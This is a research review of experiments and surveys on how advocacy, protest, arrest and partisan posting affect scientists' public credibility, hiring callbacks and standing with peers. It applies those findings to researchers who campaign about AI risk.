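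Only one of the eight proposals lowered Wilson's credibility. It fell by 0.38 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, when he called for a law requiring every American to get an annual flu shot. But it rose by 0.26 points when he proposed restricting development on the coast, which participants also considered controversial. Uncontroversial proposals, such as tax rebates for solar panels, raised his credibility by almost 0.3 points on climate change and severe weather and made no reliable difference on the other two topics. Participants' political ideology did not explain the pattern.

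Beall and colleagues suggest that compulsory vaccination felt more personal because it would affect everyone, while few people own land by the sea. If they are right, an AI researcher risks little by proposing that companies publish their safety tests, which would take nothing away from most readers. Proposing a halt that took away tools people use at work could be riskier, like proposing compulsory flu shots. But this is a guess based on a single topic, and the four controversial proposals differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

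Participants in the same experiment also reported what they thought Wilson's motives were. Those who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible, and those who suspected self-promotion found him less credible. Participants who thought he wanted to persuade people found him slightly more credible on flu and climate change, and did not find him less credible on any topic. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, suspected political motives made no difference. These findings are correlations, because the researchers did not assign the motives at random, and participants who already liked Wilson may have credited him with better ones.

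An earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, which Beall and colleagues describe, did manipulate what the audience expected. A persuasive message lowered trust among people led to believe that climate scientists aim to inform, but raised it among people led to believe that the scientists aim to persuade. The result fits Pielke's view that stealth advocates are worse than open ones, and it suggests that an AI researcher who campaigns should say so.

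### A Dutch professor and his garden

The most favorable result for advocates comes from *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the answers of 996 Dutch adults who had read a short article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version by a fictional professor of ecology and climate. The other half read a version in which the professor added that he had removed the tiles from his own garden, told readers to do the same, and said the government should encourage it.

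Readers found the advocating professor slightly more credible. The researchers also varied the illustration, which made four groups. Average credibility ratings in all four were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, and the advantage was statistically significant only after the researchers combined the groups that had read the same text. Readers rated the advocating professor higher mainly on sensitivity and care for society, and no higher on expertise. Advocacy also did not make readers feel more called to change their gardens.

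The team presented the experiment at a 2026 conference under the title *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*. "Activism" is a strong word for the article they tested, which was about garden tiles, a deliberately uncontroversial topic. The advocating version was also more personal, so some of the gain in trust may have come from the professor's story about his garden. Even on this topic, opinion split slightly. Readers who worried about climate change tended to prefer the advocate, while the least worried tended to prefer the neutral professor.

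The garden may have helped for another reason. Van Sebille and colleagues cite experiments by Attari and others in which climate scientists lost a great deal of credibility when readers learned that the scientists had large carbon footprints. The obvious equivalent in AI is a researcher who warns that advanced AI could kill everyone while being paid to build it, though nobody seems to have tested whether audiences object.

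### Protest and arrest

Only a few experiments cover activism. In the earliest, published in 2024, the psychologist Ronald Friedman gave American undergraduates a mock news article about a scientist who warned that climate change was slowing the world's winds. Some students read that police had arrested the scientist at a protest, while others read about a scientist with milder methods. Those who read about the arrest worried more about the danger and found the scientist no less credible. The students leaned left and strongly supported environmental action.

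Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, used a larger and more varied sample. In October 2024 they showed 2,856 American adults a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The article described either a legal march or a blockade at which police made arrests. Some respondents read only about ordinary citizens. Others read that an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, had endorsed the protest without joining it, and the rest read that he had taken part.

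Participants trusted Fraser about as much when he protested as when he only endorsed the protest. If anything, they trusted him slightly more when he protested. The authors concluded that scientists can protest without fear of losing credibility, but they classed their evidence on Fraser's own credibility as weak. The Bayes factor was 1.85, meaning that the data were less than twice as likely if protesting had no effect as if it had one.

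Participants who read only about ordinary citizens could not rate Fraser, because he did not appear in their article. The comparison was therefore between two advocates, since an endorsement is itself advocacy, and the experiment can't show how supporting the protest at all affected Fraser's credibility.

Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, added a comparison with a scientist who did not engage in activism. In their first study, 491 American participants each read two statements by environmental scientists. The activist belonged to environmental groups, attended rallies and wrote to legislators, while the other scientist gave interviews and wrote for the public. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65.

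That gap had an effect size (d) of 0.15, meaning that the average ratings differed by 0.15 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the activist would be lower than a randomly chosen rating of the other scientist about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Participants also thought the activist a little more hypocritical, but they found the two scientists equally moral and friendly and agreed with them about equally.

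The second study, with 636 participants, tested civil disobedience. The activist organised street protests outside company offices and had recently been in a group that police arrested for blocking trains. The comparison scientist taught classes, organised a lecture series and answered questions from students and colleagues.

| What participants rated | Scientist who taught | Scientist arrested at a protest | Effect size (d) |
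|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 8.15 | 6.71 | 0.54 |
| Expertise (1–7) | 6.24 | 5.42 | 0.63 |
| Integrity (1–7) | 5.98 | 5.33 | 0.47 |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 6.07 | 5.07 | 0.67 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7, higher is worse) | 1.75 | 2.49 | 0.52 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.13 | 0.25 |

The largest loss was in benevolence, which covers being considerate, responsible and ethical. The Dutch professor had gained on a similar quality, care for society. Speaking up may therefore improve the public's view of a scientist's intentions, and an arrest may undo that improvement.

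The arrest lowered the scientist's credibility rating from 7.79 to 5.98 among participants who did not consider themselves activists, but only from 8.88 to 8.10 among those who did. Left-leaning participants and those with more trust in science also penalised the arrested scientist less. The arrested scientist's average rating was still 6.71 out of 10, well above the midpoint, and most participants did not dismiss the scientist.

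### Why the protest experiments disagree

Thürmer and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the earlier studies to the lack of a comparison with scientists who stay out of the protest. Suppose people rate a scientist who stays out at 8 out of 10, one who endorses the protest at 6.8, and one who joins it at 6.7. A study that compares joining with endorsing finds a loss of only 0.1 points, while a study that compares joining with staying out finds a loss of 1.3. Most of the damage would come from taking a side in public, so an advocate who had already signed an open letter would lose little more by marching.

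The arrested scientist's ratings offer some support for this explanation. Thürmer and colleagues copied the description of the arrest from Friedman's experiment, and their participants gave the scientist a credibility of 6.71, against 6.11 from Friedman's students. The arrested scientist did no worse with the new audience. What the new study added was the scientist with a rating of 8.15. (Descriptions of Friedman's comparison groups conflict. Thürmer and colleagues write in one place that he included a scientist who only taught, and in another that he had no scientist without activism.)

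The comparison group does not obviously explain why the two studies differ on trust beyond the individual scientist. Dablander and colleagues also asked about trust in environmental scientists in general, which let them include the participants who had read only about ordinary citizens. They found very strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 38) that Fraser's involvement made no difference to this trust. Thürmer and colleagues found that an arrest lowered trust in the scientist's field. Reading about their devoted teacher may have raised trust in the field, which reading about ordinary citizens would not do.

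Another possibility is that many of Dablander's participants barely noticed Fraser. When asked to summarise the article, only 29% of those who had read about him mentioned a scientist joining or endorsing the protest. Thürmer's participants could hardly miss the arrest, because each text was about one person and they read about two scientists in a row. Reading about both also invites people to look for the difference and react to it.

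The Thürmer vignettes also differed in more than activism. In the first study, the activist said that their research was closely aligned with their politics and that they saw no strong divide between the two, while the other scientist claimed to speak as "a neutral expert". Readers could have rated the activist lower for that statement even if they didn't object to the rallies. The accompanying pictures showed the activist among demonstrators and the other scientist alone on a city street.

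In the second study, the comparison scientist had a lecture series and gave students "evidence-based information". The arrested scientist had no similar achievement outside the lab, so some of the gap in perceived expertise may reflect credit for teaching. The description of the activist also combined the arrest with organising protests and calling for drastic action, so the study can't isolate how much of the loss came from the arrest. The difference between the two studies also doesn't measure the additional credibility lost by breaking the law, because the comparison scientist changed as well.

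The estimate of d = 0.54 is therefore plausible for a particular combination of activist behaviors, but probably too high for an arrest alone. The estimate of 0.15 for conventional activism, already small, may be too high for the same reason. Neither study showed the same participants a silent scientist, an endorser and a protester, a comparison that would settle most of the dispute.

Results were more divided for a real protest, the March for Science in April 2017. According to Thürmer and colleagues, the political scientist Matthew Motta ran surveys just before and after the march and found that liberals came to think better of scientists and conservatives came to think worse of them. Averaging the two groups together would hide much of that change.

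### Partisan posts

Alabrese and colleagues measured the same kind of division using Twitter profiles of invented academics. They showed 1,704 American adults five profiles each, randomly varying the academic's gender, field, seniority and university. A short biography and a real tweet signalled whether the academic was a strong or moderate Democrat, a strong or moderate Republican, or neutral. Participants rated each academic's credibility from 0 to 10 and said how willing they would be to read an opinion piece by someone similar.

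Participants rated academics who were moderate Democrats 7% less credible than neutral academics, moderate Republicans 9% less, strong Democrats 11% less, and strong Republicans 39% less. Willingness to read followed nearly the same pattern. The main results held when the team repeated the experiment with 2,000 new participants, and when it nudged another group to rate partisan academics higher or lower.

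The averages conceal a large difference between the parties' supporters.

| Academic's profile | Change in credibility among Democratic participants | Change in credibility among Republican participants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | About the same as neutral | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | About the same as neutral | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −60% | −12% |

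Only strong Republicans lost noticeable credibility with their own side. The particular tweet may partly explain this, since readers can object to what a post says as well as to the party behind it.

Prestigious universities and senior positions raised credibility overall, but political affiliation affected the ratings more than any other attribute. Whether the academic worked in the tweet's field made no difference, so an AI researcher can't rely on expertise to protect their credibility after a partisan post about AI.

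A warning about AI does not identify the speaker's party the way a slogan about abortion does, so in that respect party politics is a poor stand-in for AI risk. But a further test by the same team suggests that researchers can seem partisan without meaning to. When economists in the profiles shared research on a politically charged topic, without any sign of their own affiliation, participants who disliked the conclusion found them less credible. If opinions on AI regulation come to follow party lines, researchers who publish findings on it could lose credibility in the same way.

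The team also surveyed 135 journalists from several countries, who are closer to being gatekeepers than the general public is. Each saw three profiles, this time with a biography but no tweet. They rated the strong Republican 33% less credible than the neutral scientist and were 40% less willing to feature his or her opinion piece in a newsletter. For the strong Democrat, the penalties were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

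About 62% of the journalists were liberal, which explains most of that asymmetry. Liberal journalists penalised Republican scientists by 42% to 56%, while conservative journalists penalised Democratic scientists by 18% to 28%. Journalists favoured their own side despite their professional experience, and even though they could earn a bonus if readers liked the piece they picked.

### Warnings about AI

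No published experiment appears to have measured whether AI experts lose credibility by warning that AI is dangerous or by protesting. The nearest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), measured whether an audience came to share the warning. It surveyed people before and after a March 2026 Harvard event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 attendees who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

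Of the attendees who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. Newcomers evidently did not dismiss the speakers as cranks. But the attendees had chosen to come and were already worried, there was no comparison group, and nobody asked them to rate the speakers. People who hire for AI policy jobs probably know the arguments already, and in that respect resemble the experts more than the newcomers.

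Expressing fear or optimism did not significantly change a scientist's credibility in one climate experiment. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, van Eck and van der Meer (2025) had 882 American adults read a blog post by a fictional Professor Wilson, who was neutral, optimistic or "extremely scared" about the future. His credibility averaged 4.86 out of 7 when he was neutral, 5.02 when optimistic and 5.01 when scared. Readers found the scared version more emotional, but it did not make them think climate change was more dangerous.

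This should somewhat reassure anyone who worries that showing fear will brand them an alarmist. However, Wilson feared that society would struggle to make the changes needed, which is much milder than a forecast of human extinction. Most readers had also heard about climate change for decades. When AI risk is new to an audience, an expert's fear may be harder to accept, or it may be easier because fewer people have made up their minds. Van Eck and van der Meer also cite earlier work in which scientists' reputations suffered when they presented policy conclusions as imperatives, so saying "governments must halt development" could hurt an AI expert's reputation more than saying "I am frightened".

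### From public ratings to gatekeepers

Some jobs, such as those that involve giving interviews and testifying, require public credibility. A think tank director hiring for such a job could reasonably use these experiments to predict how audiences would respond to a candidate. The experiments suggest that a record of recommending AI policy should rarely be a problem, while an arrest or years of partisan posts would make some of the audience less receptive. The journalists' answers also matter, because a researcher is less useful to a think tank if no one will publish their op-eds.

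For most other jobs, the ratings don't measure what the gatekeeper judges. Participants decide whether to believe a scientist's findings, while a civil service manager or clearance adjudicator mostly judges loyalty and reliability. Someone could find an arrested researcher credible on AI and still not want them in a ministry.

Participants also know very little about the people they rate and lose nothing by rating them badly. In the second Thürmer study, activism took up most of a four-sentence description. In a real application it might be one line on a CV that also lists publications, references and ten years of work, and these would probably dilute its effect. But a manager choosing between two similar finalists is in much the same position as Thürmer's participants, who read about two scientists one after the other. A small difference could decide such a choice, and only experiments that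 send applications to employers can show how often it does.

The ratings are most useful outside the experiments as evidence of how much people disagree. In both the Thürmer and the Alabrese experiments, the penalty for activism or partisanship varied with the rater's politics, and there is little reason to expect gatekeepers to be an exception.

An arrest would hurt an applicant who needs the approval of everyone on a panel much more than the fall in average credibility suggests, because it also increases disagreement. In the second Thürmer study, the arrest lowered the average credibility rating and raised the standard deviation from 2.06 to 2.94. If the ratings followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true on a scale that stops at 10, about 6% of people would rate the teacher below 5, and 28% would rate the arrested scientist that low. On a panel of three people drawn at random from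 the participants, the chance that at least one would give such a low rating would be about 18% for the teacher and 63% for the arrested scientist.

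## Hiring experiments and follow-up studies of former activists

Someone who rates an invented scientist badly faces no consequences, but an employer who ignores a good application may lose a good worker. Researchers use correspondence studies to see how employers behave when the choice is real. They invent applicants with equivalent qualifications, add a detail such as a campaign job to some of the CVs at random, and send the applications to employers with advertised vacancies. Then they count callbacks, which are invitations to interview or other positive replies. A reliable gap in callbacks between CVs with and without the detail shows that employers reacted to it.

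Hiring experiments usually divide the callback rate of applicants with the detail being tested by the rate of those without it. A ratio of 0.75 means a 25% lower callback rate. The applicants are invented and can't attend interviews, so the method covers only the first stage of hiring. It also doesn't show why some employers didn't reply.

*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) collected 306 hiring experiments from 2005 to 2020, with more than 900,000 applications. Almost half of the experiments concerned race and national origin. Only one concerned political affiliation and only one concerned union membership, too few to combine.

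### Campaign work on a CV

Karen Gift and Thomas Gift ran the one experiment on political affiliation, which Polarization Research Lab's *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* summarises. Over four months around the 2012 presidential election, they answered 400 job ads in heavily Republican Collin County, Texas, and heavily Democratic Alameda County, California. Each employer received three CVs from young male graduates. One applicant had worked on a Republican campaign, one on a Democratic campaign, and one for a trade organisation with no party ties. A focus group had judged the CVs equal in skill and experience.

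| Applicant's past work | Callback rate in the Republican county | Callback rate in the Democratic county |
|---|---|---|
| Republican campaign | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| Trade organisation | 17.1% | 9.6% |
| Democratic campaign | 14.1% | 10.1% |

Applicants from the locally unpopular party got about a fifth fewer callbacks than nonpartisan applicants in both counties. Applicants from the popular party got slightly more callbacks than nonpartisan applicants, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

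The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. If each county supplied half the ads, the unpopular party's applicants got about 44 callbacks from 400 applications and the nonpartisan applicants got about 53, so the penalty was roughly ten callbacks. Gift and Gift also used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass.

A campaign job mostly affected which employers responded to an applicant, rather than how many did. Across equal numbers of applications in both counties, an applicant with a Republican record would have heard back from about 14% of employers, compared with 13% for a nonpartisan record and 12% for a Democratic one. Applicants can reduce the penalty by choosing where to apply, but AI policy may have too few employers for this. If an applicant can find ten suitable openings in a year and each decision is independent, the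 chance of ten rejections is 15% at Collin County's response rate for nonpartisan records and 22% at its rate for Democratic ones.

Later experiments also found that people favor applicants who share their politics. In *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring* (Abel, Robbett and Stone, 2025), participants acted as employers and named the highest wage they would offer each candidate. Both Democrats and Republicans offered supporters of the other party 7.5% less on average. In the two studies in *Differences in Hireability Ratings Based on Political Orientation* (Vesper, 2026), raters who shared an applicant's political values saw the applicant as more like themselves and therefore as more hireable. Raters also scored right-wing applicants lower overall.

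### What recruiters infer from political work

In *How Do Recruiters Assess Applicants Who Express a Political Engagement?*, Moens, De Pessemier and Baert (2024) studied recruiters' reasoning, which callback rates don't show. In May 2023 they gave 250 professional recruiters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, five invented CVs each. A quarter of the CVs listed a post as board member, secretary or treasurer in the local branch of one of seven parties, ranging from left-wing socialists to right-wing nationalists. Another quarter listed a similar post in a nonpolitical body, such as a food bank or carnival committee. The rest listed neither.

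Recruiters thought the party officers less creative, open-minded and empathetic than applicants without an outside post, but more assertive and less emotionally sensitive. But on average, they were about as willing to interview and hire the party officers as the other applicants. The combined score for the two intentions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.03 points higher for party officers, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

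The effect depended on the party, however. Officers of the green party scored 0.74 points higher on the interview question and 0.42 points higher on the hiring question. Right-wing nationalists scored 0.93 points lower on hiring, and their smaller drop on the interview question could have been due to chance. Moens and colleagues suggest that recruiters would give nationalists an interview but expect them to show unwelcome traits at it. If so, correspondence studies, which measure only callbacks, miss part of the penalty for unpopular politics.

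The green party result is encouraging for applicants with an environmental cause on their CV, but the advantage disappeared for women. The treasurer of an established party is also more conventional than someone who organises blockades.

The effect of a party post on hireability was almost a full point worse in jobs that required higher education, as nearly all policy and research jobs do. Since the overall effect was close to zero, this implies that a post helped applicants for jobs such as fast food cook and hurt applicants for jobs such as economist. Moens and colleagues tested many combinations of this kind, which makes a false positive more likely, but this was among the strongest results, and most of the personality ratings showed the same pattern.

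Unlike Gift and Gift, the Flemish study found no sign that recruiters favored their own party. Belgium has many parties, which may make its politics less of a contest between two sides. If so, the Flemish result could be a better guide to AI risk advocacy for as long as the issue cuts across party lines. But 250 recruiters divided among seven parties are too few to rule out a moderate bias. The recruiters also knew they were in a study, and none had to work with the person they chose.

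### Activism and group identity

A line on a CV can reveal both who an applicant is and what they campaigned for. The sociologist András Tilcsik's *Pride and Prejudice* (2011), a correspondence study of discrimination against gay men, was designed to separate the two. He sent pairs of CVs to 1,769 American job ads. One applicant had been treasurer of a gay campus organisation, and the other had been treasurer of a progressive and socialist group. If the second applicant had listed no organisation, employers could have preferred him because they disliked either gay men or left-wing campus activists.

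In Tilcsik's experiment, the gay applicant got callbacks from 7.2% of employers and the socialist from 11.5%. Left-wing activism could hardly explain the gap, because both applicants appeared to be left-wing activists. But Tilcsik didn't include an applicant who belonged to no political group, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the socialist also lost callbacks because of his activism.

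Lippens and colleagues raised the opposite possibility, that employers object to the activism more than to the orientation. When they pooled experiments on sexual orientation, applicants who belonged to a gay or bisexual organisation got 35% fewer positive replies than the comparison applicants, while those who stated a same-sex orientation directly got no fewer. But only two experiments tested direct statements, in different institutional settings from the others. Without two outlying experiments, the penalty for membership fell to 21% and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Tilcsik's comparison is the better evidence, because the same kinds of employers saw both applicants, and it suggests that activism is not the main reason for the penalty in the United States.

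Employers can also mistake ordinary volunteering for activism because of an applicant's identity, and penalise the applicant for it. Castel (2018), in *When Do-Gooders are Cast as Rabble-Rousers*, found that people rated a Black candidate who volunteered for an organisation serving a Black community as less hireable than one who volunteered for an organisation serving a White community. Castel argues that White evaluators take the first kind of work as a sign of a politicized identity and a commitment to collective action. Someone who helped run a university discussion group on AI safety could face a mild version of this problem if the employer sees AI safety as a protest movement.

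### Protest and advocacy work

No published correspondence study appears to have used CVs that list a climate protest or a campaign about AI. Hurst and Oseguera (2025) registered a plan for the closest test in *NGO Experience and Employer Interest*. They planned to send 12,000 CVs to 6,000 American for-profit employers, pairing an applicant who had worked for a nongovernmental organisation with one who had not. Some applicants would also list a college activist club.

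According to the plan, employers may want someone who knows how to deal with outside pressure on a company, or they may fear that a committed activist would disrupt the business. The experiment is large enough to detect a drop in the callback rate from 6% to 5%, a relative drop about as large as the penalty Gift and Gift found. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results. The results will come from for-profit employers, so they will be better evidence of former campaigners' chances at a bank than at a government ministry.

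The evidence on arrests is better. For *The Edge of Stigma* (2014), the sociologist Christopher Uggen and colleagues sent pairs of young men to apply in person for 300 entry-level jobs. One man in each pair reported a single arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction. The men who reported an arrest had a callback rate about four percentage points lower. Police often charge protesters with disorderly conduct, so the result is directly relevant to activists who were arrested but not convicted. But the employers in the study had no reason to think the arrest was political. An employer may see a protester who explains the arrest as less of a risk than someone who got into a fight, or may have more doubts about the protester's loyalty.

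Leaving a protest off a CV might not hide it, because some employers look applicants up online. But the applicant at least avoids presenting it as a qualification to an employer who doesn't consider it one.

Inside a company, the reward for activism can depend on whether it brings in business. The University of Bath's *Why purpose doesn't always pay* describes 58 interviews with members of climate activist groups at a large professional services firm. Some used their activism to build expertise that helped to win clients, and senior leaders recognised their work. Others, often more senior, used it to build networks and create formal sustainability roles. Those who acted mainly out of environmental or social purpose often got little credit, and some hid their activism from their managers. These are the interviewees' own accounts, and people who advance easily credit their own efforts. Still,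 the same pattern is plausible for AI, because a firm can sell a safety testing service developed by a worried consultant but would lose revenue if it refused AI clients at a colleague's urging.

### From office jobs to AI policy

Most employers in the correspondence studies were filling junior jobs in which the applicant's politics were irrelevant. A firm hiring a sales representative learns little of use from a campaign job, so nothing offsets any dislike of the politics. A think tank hiring for AI policy may count the same job as relevant experience. The experiments therefore probably understate the benefit of an advocacy record in policy work. They could also understate the harm, since an employer with its own position on AI has a practical reason to reject someone who has campaigned against that position.

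Policy employers also hire differently. The employers in Gift and Gift's experiment knew the applicants only from their written applications, and a busy manager at a small firm may spend only a minute on each CV. Policy employers often ask for writing samples and call people they know. The experiment is probably most relevant to a recent graduate who applies for a research assistant job in an office where they have no contacts. Callback rates from Texas in 2012 are close to useless for predicting how officials would treat an applicant who had spent three years lobbying them.

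### Freedom Summer and its no-shows

To learn whether activism affects a whole career, researchers have to follow activists for decades and compare them with people who weren't activists. Popular accounts of the 1960s didn't make that comparison. Mamoru Tsukada described the prevailing image of the decade's activists as people who "sold out" or settled down. In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), the sociologist Doug McAdam noted that only 2% to 4% of the baby boom generation had taken an active part. The fact that many baby boomers became comfortable professionals is therefore very weak evidence about what happened to the activists among them.

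McAdam had an unusually good comparison group. In the summer of 1964, hundreds of volunteers, mostly white students from northern universities, went to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in "freedom schools". Segregationists murdered three civil rights workers in the first days of the campaign, known as Freedom Summer. McAdam found the application forms of 720 people who went and 241 "no-shows", who had been accepted but did not go. In the early 1980s he surveyed 212 of the volunteers and 118 of the no-shows.

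Almost twenty years after the campaign, the volunteers were further to the left than the no-shows and more active in politics. They also tended to have lower incomes and less stable work histories, and fewer were married. Both groups had applied for the same dangerous campaign, so general idealism can't easily explain the differences.

Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties* describes McAdam's analysis of why some applicants were more active than others in later years. Going to Mississippi had by far the largest coefficient, though comparing coefficients can be misleading when one variable is yes-or-no and another is a number of years. Applicants who had spent more of the 1960s unemployed or underemployed also tended to be more active. Activism can make it hard to keep a job, but people without steady work also have more time for activism, so we can't tell from this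 association which came first.

The no-shows were not a random group either. McAdam had found earlier that previous activism and ties to supportive networks helped draw applicants to Mississippi. People with that background might have chosen less conventional careers even if the campaign had been cancelled.

### Choice and exclusion

Lower incomes among former activists do not show that employers rejected them, because the activists may have chosen lower-paid work. In a hypothetical example, no employer rejects anyone, teachers earn $30,000, and managers earn $50,000. If 60% of the volunteers teach and the rest are managers, they earn $38,000 on average. If only 30% of the people who signed up but did not take part teach, and the rest are managers, that group earns $44,000 on average. The volunteers therefore earn 14% less.

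Activists' own choices probably also explain much of the real gap. Follow-up studies of 1960s activists found many of them in teaching and other helping professions, where pay is modest and idealism is an asset. They had also kept their politics. McAdam wrote in *Freedom Summer*, as quoted in Milan's *Personal costs of activism*, that the volunteers had "remained idealists in a cynical age". People who think that way may not apply to a bank in the first place. Employers in 1975 also had no quick way to find out that an applicant had spent the summer of 1964 in Mississippi, unless the applicant mentioned it.

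Ordinary protesters seem to have faced milder consequences. In *Explaining the Political and Personal Consequences of Protest* (1997), the sociologists Darren Sherkat and Jean Blocker used a panel that had followed members of the high school class of 1965 into adulthood. By 1982, those who had joined the protests of the Vietnam era had more education than their classmates and more often worked in knowledge and service professions. They also married later and were less likely to have children. The protesters had already differed from their classmates before they protested, so protest doesn't fully explain their additional education. But the results don't suggest that employers blacklisted them.

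Some activists have been kept out of careers they wanted. From 1972, West Germany screened applicants for public service jobs for loyalty to the constitution and rejected more than a thousand, many of them on the left or hoping to teach. Average incomes don't show whether former activists were rejected like this or preferred lower-paid work such as teaching. Researchers would need to know which jobs they applied for and how equally qualified applicants without an activist past fared.

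Reviews of the research don't fill this gap. *The biographical consequences of protest and activism* (Vestergren, Drury and Hammar Chiriac, 2016) divides the changes reported in earlier studies into objective ones, such as work and marriage, and subjective ones, such as identity and confidence. Work is one of many changes it lists, and most of the underlying studies examine how activism changes the activist. Few were designed to measure how employers react to activists.

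McAdam doubted that the Freedom Summer results would carry over to other kinds of service. In a talk on Teach for America, a program that places graduates in schools in poor areas, he argued that each experience had its own historical and cultural setting, according to Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America*. AI advocacy differs greatly from volunteering in Mississippi in 1964, since signing a letter or lobbying for a bill doesn't endanger anyone's life and is unlikely to transform a person's politics in a single summer.

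The two groups also have different career aims. Many of the volunteers moved on to the antiwar, student and women's movements, which drew them away from conventional careers. AI advocates who want to work in government or research are trying to enter the institutions they hope to influence, and they can find paid work on the same issue between applications, so their choices may cost them less income than the volunteers' did. But they face a greater risk of exclusion, because a hiring manager can now find a 22-year-old's protest in seconds, and can still find it when the applicant is 40.

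## How scientists judge colleagues who advocate

A researcher's career depends on other researchers, who sit on hiring committees and review papers and grant applications. Many climate scientists fear that these colleagues will think worse of them if they advocate. The little evidence on how colleagues actually react is more encouraging, but weak. The evidence about AI researchers is mostly indirect, because no published survey appears to have asked them what they think of colleagues who warn of human extinction.

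### What climate scientists fear from one another

Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 scientists in 2018, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. The interviewees raised two main objections to advocacy. Some thought it could bias research or make it look biased, for instance when a scientist presents an open question as settled to spur action. Others objected to scientists who speak as authorities outside their field, because a lay audience can't tell where the expertise ends. Saying "I speak as a citizen" didn't help much, since audiences still saw the speaker as an expert.

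The interviewees worried most about losing the trust of other scientists, who decide whether their research counts as sound. One recalled a senior researcher publicly accusing a group that obviously included the interviewee of only wanting exposure and fame. Others feared being "tarred with the same brush" when a colleague spoke out. But some suspected that scientists accuse each other of bias mainly when they dislike what a finding implies.

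Many of the younger interviewees wanted to advocate more but worried about their careers, and some were prepared to wait until they had a reputation for sound research.

Other interviewees considered warning the public a duty. One compared a silent scientist to a doctor who doesn't tell a patient they have cancer, and another thought that scientists owe the public something for the millions of dollars it spends on their work. One scientist who had kept quiet was still accused of implicitly supporting the other side.

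The interviews show what scientists worry about, but not how often they punish colleagues for advocacy. The fear is common enough that Jane Lubchenco, a former president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, listed criticism from colleagues among seven reasons academics are ambivalent about public engagement (Boykoff and Oonk 2020).

### How many scientists advocate

Fabian Dablander and others surveyed more than 9,000 researchers from all disciplines about climate change, according to the University of Amsterdam (2024). Many had already advocated or protested, and *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* compares how many had done so with how many said they were willing to.

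| Form of engagement | Had done it | Willing to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 29% | 58% |
| Legal protest | 23% | 47% |
| Civil disobedience | 10% | 45% |

These figures are probably too high for scientists in general, because people who care about climate change are more likely to answer a survey about it. Respondents may also overstate their willingness to break the law, since telling a researcher about it has no consequences. Still, Dablander and colleagues noted in their later paper on protest that more respondents agreed than disagreed that scientists should do more advocacy and protest. If that is even roughly representative, climate advocates have more supporters than critics among their colleagues.

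The survey team explains the gap between willingness and action with a two-step model. Scientists first have to become willing to advocate, and at this step they are held back by fear of losing credibility, fear of repercussions, doubts about whether protest works and a feeling of having little in common with activists. Willing scientists then have to find the time, the skills and a group to join. On this account, worries about reputation mainly reduce the number of scientists who want to advocate, and have less effect on whether willing scientists act.

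The division may not be that clear. *How scientists can contribute* mentions that willing scientists also worry about their reputation and job prospects. In a survey of almost 2,000 British academics cited in *Actions speak louder than words*, a majority blamed a lack of time. That is probably true, but it is also easier to admit than fear about their careers.

Norms also differ between fields. *Actions speak louder than words* notes that climate researchers reported about twice as many civic actions on average as other researchers, and that a quarter of the authors surveyed from the UN's climate science panel had attended demonstrations. An advocate is therefore not unusual in a climate department, but might be the only one in a computer science department.

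### Staying within one's expertise

Alabrese and colleagues told their 128 scientists that survey participants had rated their trust in scientists who keep politics off social media at 7.2 out of 10. They then offered the scientists a small bonus for correctly guessing the rating for those who post political opinions. The scientists predicted an average loss of 30%, which would bring the rating down to about 5. The loss measured in the experiment was 16.6%, which would bring it down to about 6.

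Scientists who keep quiet because they fear public disapproval may therefore be overestimating the risk. But the question was about the public, so the answers don't show whether scientists also overestimate their colleagues' disapproval.

The scientists' own opinions are better evidence of how colleagues react. They generally found it acceptable to post political opinions on topics within one's own field but inappropriate on other topics, and they believed that most scientists agreed. They also expected posts within the field to help a scientist's reputation slightly on balance and posts outside it to hurt it slightly, though individual answers varied a lot.

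Members of the public made no such distinction in the same team's experiment, so expertise may protect an advocate better with a hiring committee than with newspaper readers.

Expertise on AI risk is hard to define, however. A machine learning researcher who explains why a safety test is unreliable is clearly within their field. If the researcher then recommends a licensing law or an international treaty, colleagues may feel that the researcher has left it. No established discipline covers forecasts of human extinction, so critics can accuse almost anyone who makes one of speaking outside their expertise.

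### An experiment on peers

In *The role of gender in peer-group perceptions of climate scientists’ media statements*, Armstrong and Adamson (2021) tested how scientists rate a colleague who advocates. They emailed 1,465 environmental scientists in Britain, and 91 completed the survey. Respondents all read the same invented interview, which mixed climate science with advocacy, but each saw it with the name and photograph of one of four scientists, two men and two women. Respondents then rated that scientist on 23 attributes from 1 to 10.

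The raters found the scientist credible (median ratings of 8 or 9) but not especially impartial (about 5). Peers can evidently notice that a colleague has taken a side and still believe them. But nobody read a version without advocacy, which might have scored higher. Only 6% of the scientists responded, and the invitation said the study was about advocacy, so those with no patience for the subject may have chosen not to respond.

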